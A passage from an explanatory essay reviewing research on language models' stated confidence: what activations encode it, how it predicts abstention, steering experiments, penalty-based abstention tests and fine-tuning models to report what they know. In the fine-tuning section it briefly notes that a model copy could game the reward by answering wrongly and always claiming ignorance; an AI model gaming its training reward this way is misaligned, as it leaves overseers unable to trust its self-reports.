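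This is strong evidence that the model stores something at the line break and uses it later. Kumaran and colleagues also argue that the stored information is more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. The extra information doesn't necessarily make the rating more accurate, though. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability of the answer.

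The method affects how we should interpret the stored signal, because the researchers pasted each answer into a new prompt before asking for a rating. They point out that this produces the same activity in the model as if it had just written the answer, since that activity depends only on the preceding text. The model would therefore give the same rating if a person had typed the answer in the same place. The rating can still draw on private information, because another model would have different memories to check the answer against. But it is better described as the model's assessment of an answer than as its recollection of how it arrived at one.

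### Confidence in the answer or readiness to commit

Kumaran's later study tested whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Across all the tests, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.16. Token probabilities predicted the decision and correctness about equally well.

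When a model's confidence predicts which answers it withholds better than it predicts which are correct, that difference alone proves little. If the confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness, and the model withholds every answer rated below 60%, its confidence will predict its decisions perfectly but will predict correctness imperfectly because of the noise.

To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. If the remainder were only noise, it should have predicted neither correctness nor the decision. For the models that didn't write out their reasoning, the remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64 but correctness with only 0.49, about chance. The argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the evidence about correctness. That assumption is reasonable for these models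 but doubtful for reasoning models, where stated confidence often predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

Kumaran also found that Gemma 4's activity just after it answered, before it had received any instructions about withholding answers, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would later withhold the answer. The same activity predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66. A user who reads "90% confident" as a 90% chance of being right may therefore be learning more about the model's readiness to stand by its answer than about whether the answer is correct.

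### Do decisions follow confidence?

In a Google DeepMind study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues looked for a causal link between confidence and abstention. GPT-4o was first given 1,000 multiple-choice questions and answered 63.7% correctly. It was then given the same questions with an option to abstain and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although every question had one. It abstained on 56.6%, more often when its earlier confidence was low. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or features of its wording did.

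But GPT-4o made poor use of its confidence. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, only about 5 points better than before. The researchers report an AUROC of 0.90 for its token probabilities. If confidence in right and wrong answers were normally distributed with equal spread, withholding the least confident 57% of answers should have left a remainder that was about 94% right.

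The researchers then changed Gemma 3 27B's internal activity directly. They took the average difference in activity between high- and low-confidence questions and added or subtracted this pattern while the model answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. As it answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

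The change in abstention is large, but less surprising given how the researchers built the pattern. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the pattern reflected reluctance to abstain as well as confidence in an answer. They estimate that 67% of the effect worked through a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering, but that shift includes the change in the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the outcome they wanted to explain. Kumaran's later experiment with Gemma 4 avoids much of this problem. It used a pattern linked to stated confidence from before the model could abstain, and that pattern also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

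In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), researchers tested whether models adjust their decisions to the cost of a mistake. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. A model with confidence c should answer if

c − λ(1 − c) > 0, or c > λ/(1 + λ).

A model that loses 10 points for a wrong answer should answer only if it is more than 91% confident, and one that loses 100 points only if it is more than 99% confident. Wang and colleagues told the models the penalty and varied it from 0.1 to 100, but this hardly changed how often the models abstained. On a set of very hard expert questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, yet its decisions followed the rule only 26% of the time. Applying the rule to its stated confidence would have improved its penalty-adjusted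 score from −0.54 to −0.09.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful information about their uncertainty but failed to act on it. That is partly right, but the models' stated confidence was also too high. Even with the rule, all ten models would have scored below zero, the score of a model that never answered.

The two studies are compatible. GPT-4o's prompt advised it to play safe, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to work out how cautious to be from a numerical penalty. An internal signal can influence whether a model answers even if the model can't set the right threshold for a new penalty. The prompt's wording also matters a lot. When the DeepMind researchers told Gemma to abstain below a given level of confidence, their first prompt had little effect. They tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that worked best.

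### What training adds

Training can make a model's confidence much more informative without giving it any access to its own state. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about capital cities correctly and 20% of questions about minor athletes. If it sees equal numbers of each and learns to report 90% and 20%, it will be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.85, even though it reports the same confidence for every question about an athlete. An observer could learn the same two numbers from a record of which answers were correct.

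Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to train a model to do better than such a map from question types to numbers. They asked the model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. Their method makes many copies of the model with small random changes, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. A copy earns one point for a correct answer and another for accurately reporting whether it knows it. Without the first point, a copy could score well by answering every question wrongly and always claiming ignorance.

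They measured the results with a version of the d′ introduced earlier, comparing how often a model claims to know the answers it gets right with how often it claims to know those it gets wrong. For a small Qwen model, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02 after training. The published results imply that the model claimed to know 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong before training, and 71% and 31% afterward.

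The measure also identifies models that appear to judge their own knowledge well because they usually answer correctly. Gemini 3 Flash's claims about its knowledge were accurate 91% of the time, but it answered 93% of questions correctly, so it would have been accurate more often by always claiming to know. Its d′ was 0.68, lower than that of all five small models after training.

Park and colleagues found that the improvement extended to other sets of questions and other languages. In their most relevant test, they taught a model invented facts and then trained its self-reports only on real trivia. Its self-reports about the invented facts also improved. A learned association between trivia topics and confidence levels would not easily explain this, because the trivia contains no information about which invented facts the model learned. The result suggests that training made the model better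 at using a signal from its own memory. Researchers could test this further by giving a second model the same record of right and wrong answers and checking whether it predicts the first model's answers as well as the first model does.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) takes another approach to training, rewarding a model for desirable outputs. Faithful expression of uncertainty differs from calibration because a report can match a model's internal confidence perfectly even when that confidence is badly wrong. If a reward depends only on whether the answers were right, a model can also earn it by learning which topics are difficult. Testing whether a model has become better at monitoring its own states therefore requires changing what it knows while keeping the type of question the same, as the invented facts did.

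### From facts to forecasts

Most of these experiments use questions whose answers already exist, and many ask for a single fact. The clearest sign of private information appeared when models recalled facts, and none appeared in mathematics. A forecast of next month's inflation requires some recall, but no model can have memorised the answer. We therefore can't assume the findings about trivia apply to forecasts.

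The test also needs a different measure of success, because an observer can't simply predict whether a 30% forecast will be correct. Both models could instead give probabilities for the event, and researchers would compare their Brier scores. The observer would need the same articles and search results as the forecaster, or the forecaster might score better only because it had more information.

Even this wouldn't properly test a statement such as "30%, but I'm not very sure of that figure". As with the fair and biased coins, the doubt should show in how much the forecast changes when new evidence arrives, not in the outcome.

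Researchers could ask a model for a forecast and its confidence in it, then give the model another relevant article and measure how much the forecast changes. An observer that had seen the same material and the model's past revisions would try to predict the size of the change. If the model's stated confidence predicted the change better than the observer did, this would be evidence that the model had privileged access to how settled its forecast was. The researchers would still need to know how the forecasted events turned out to tell whether the revisions made the forecasts more accurate.
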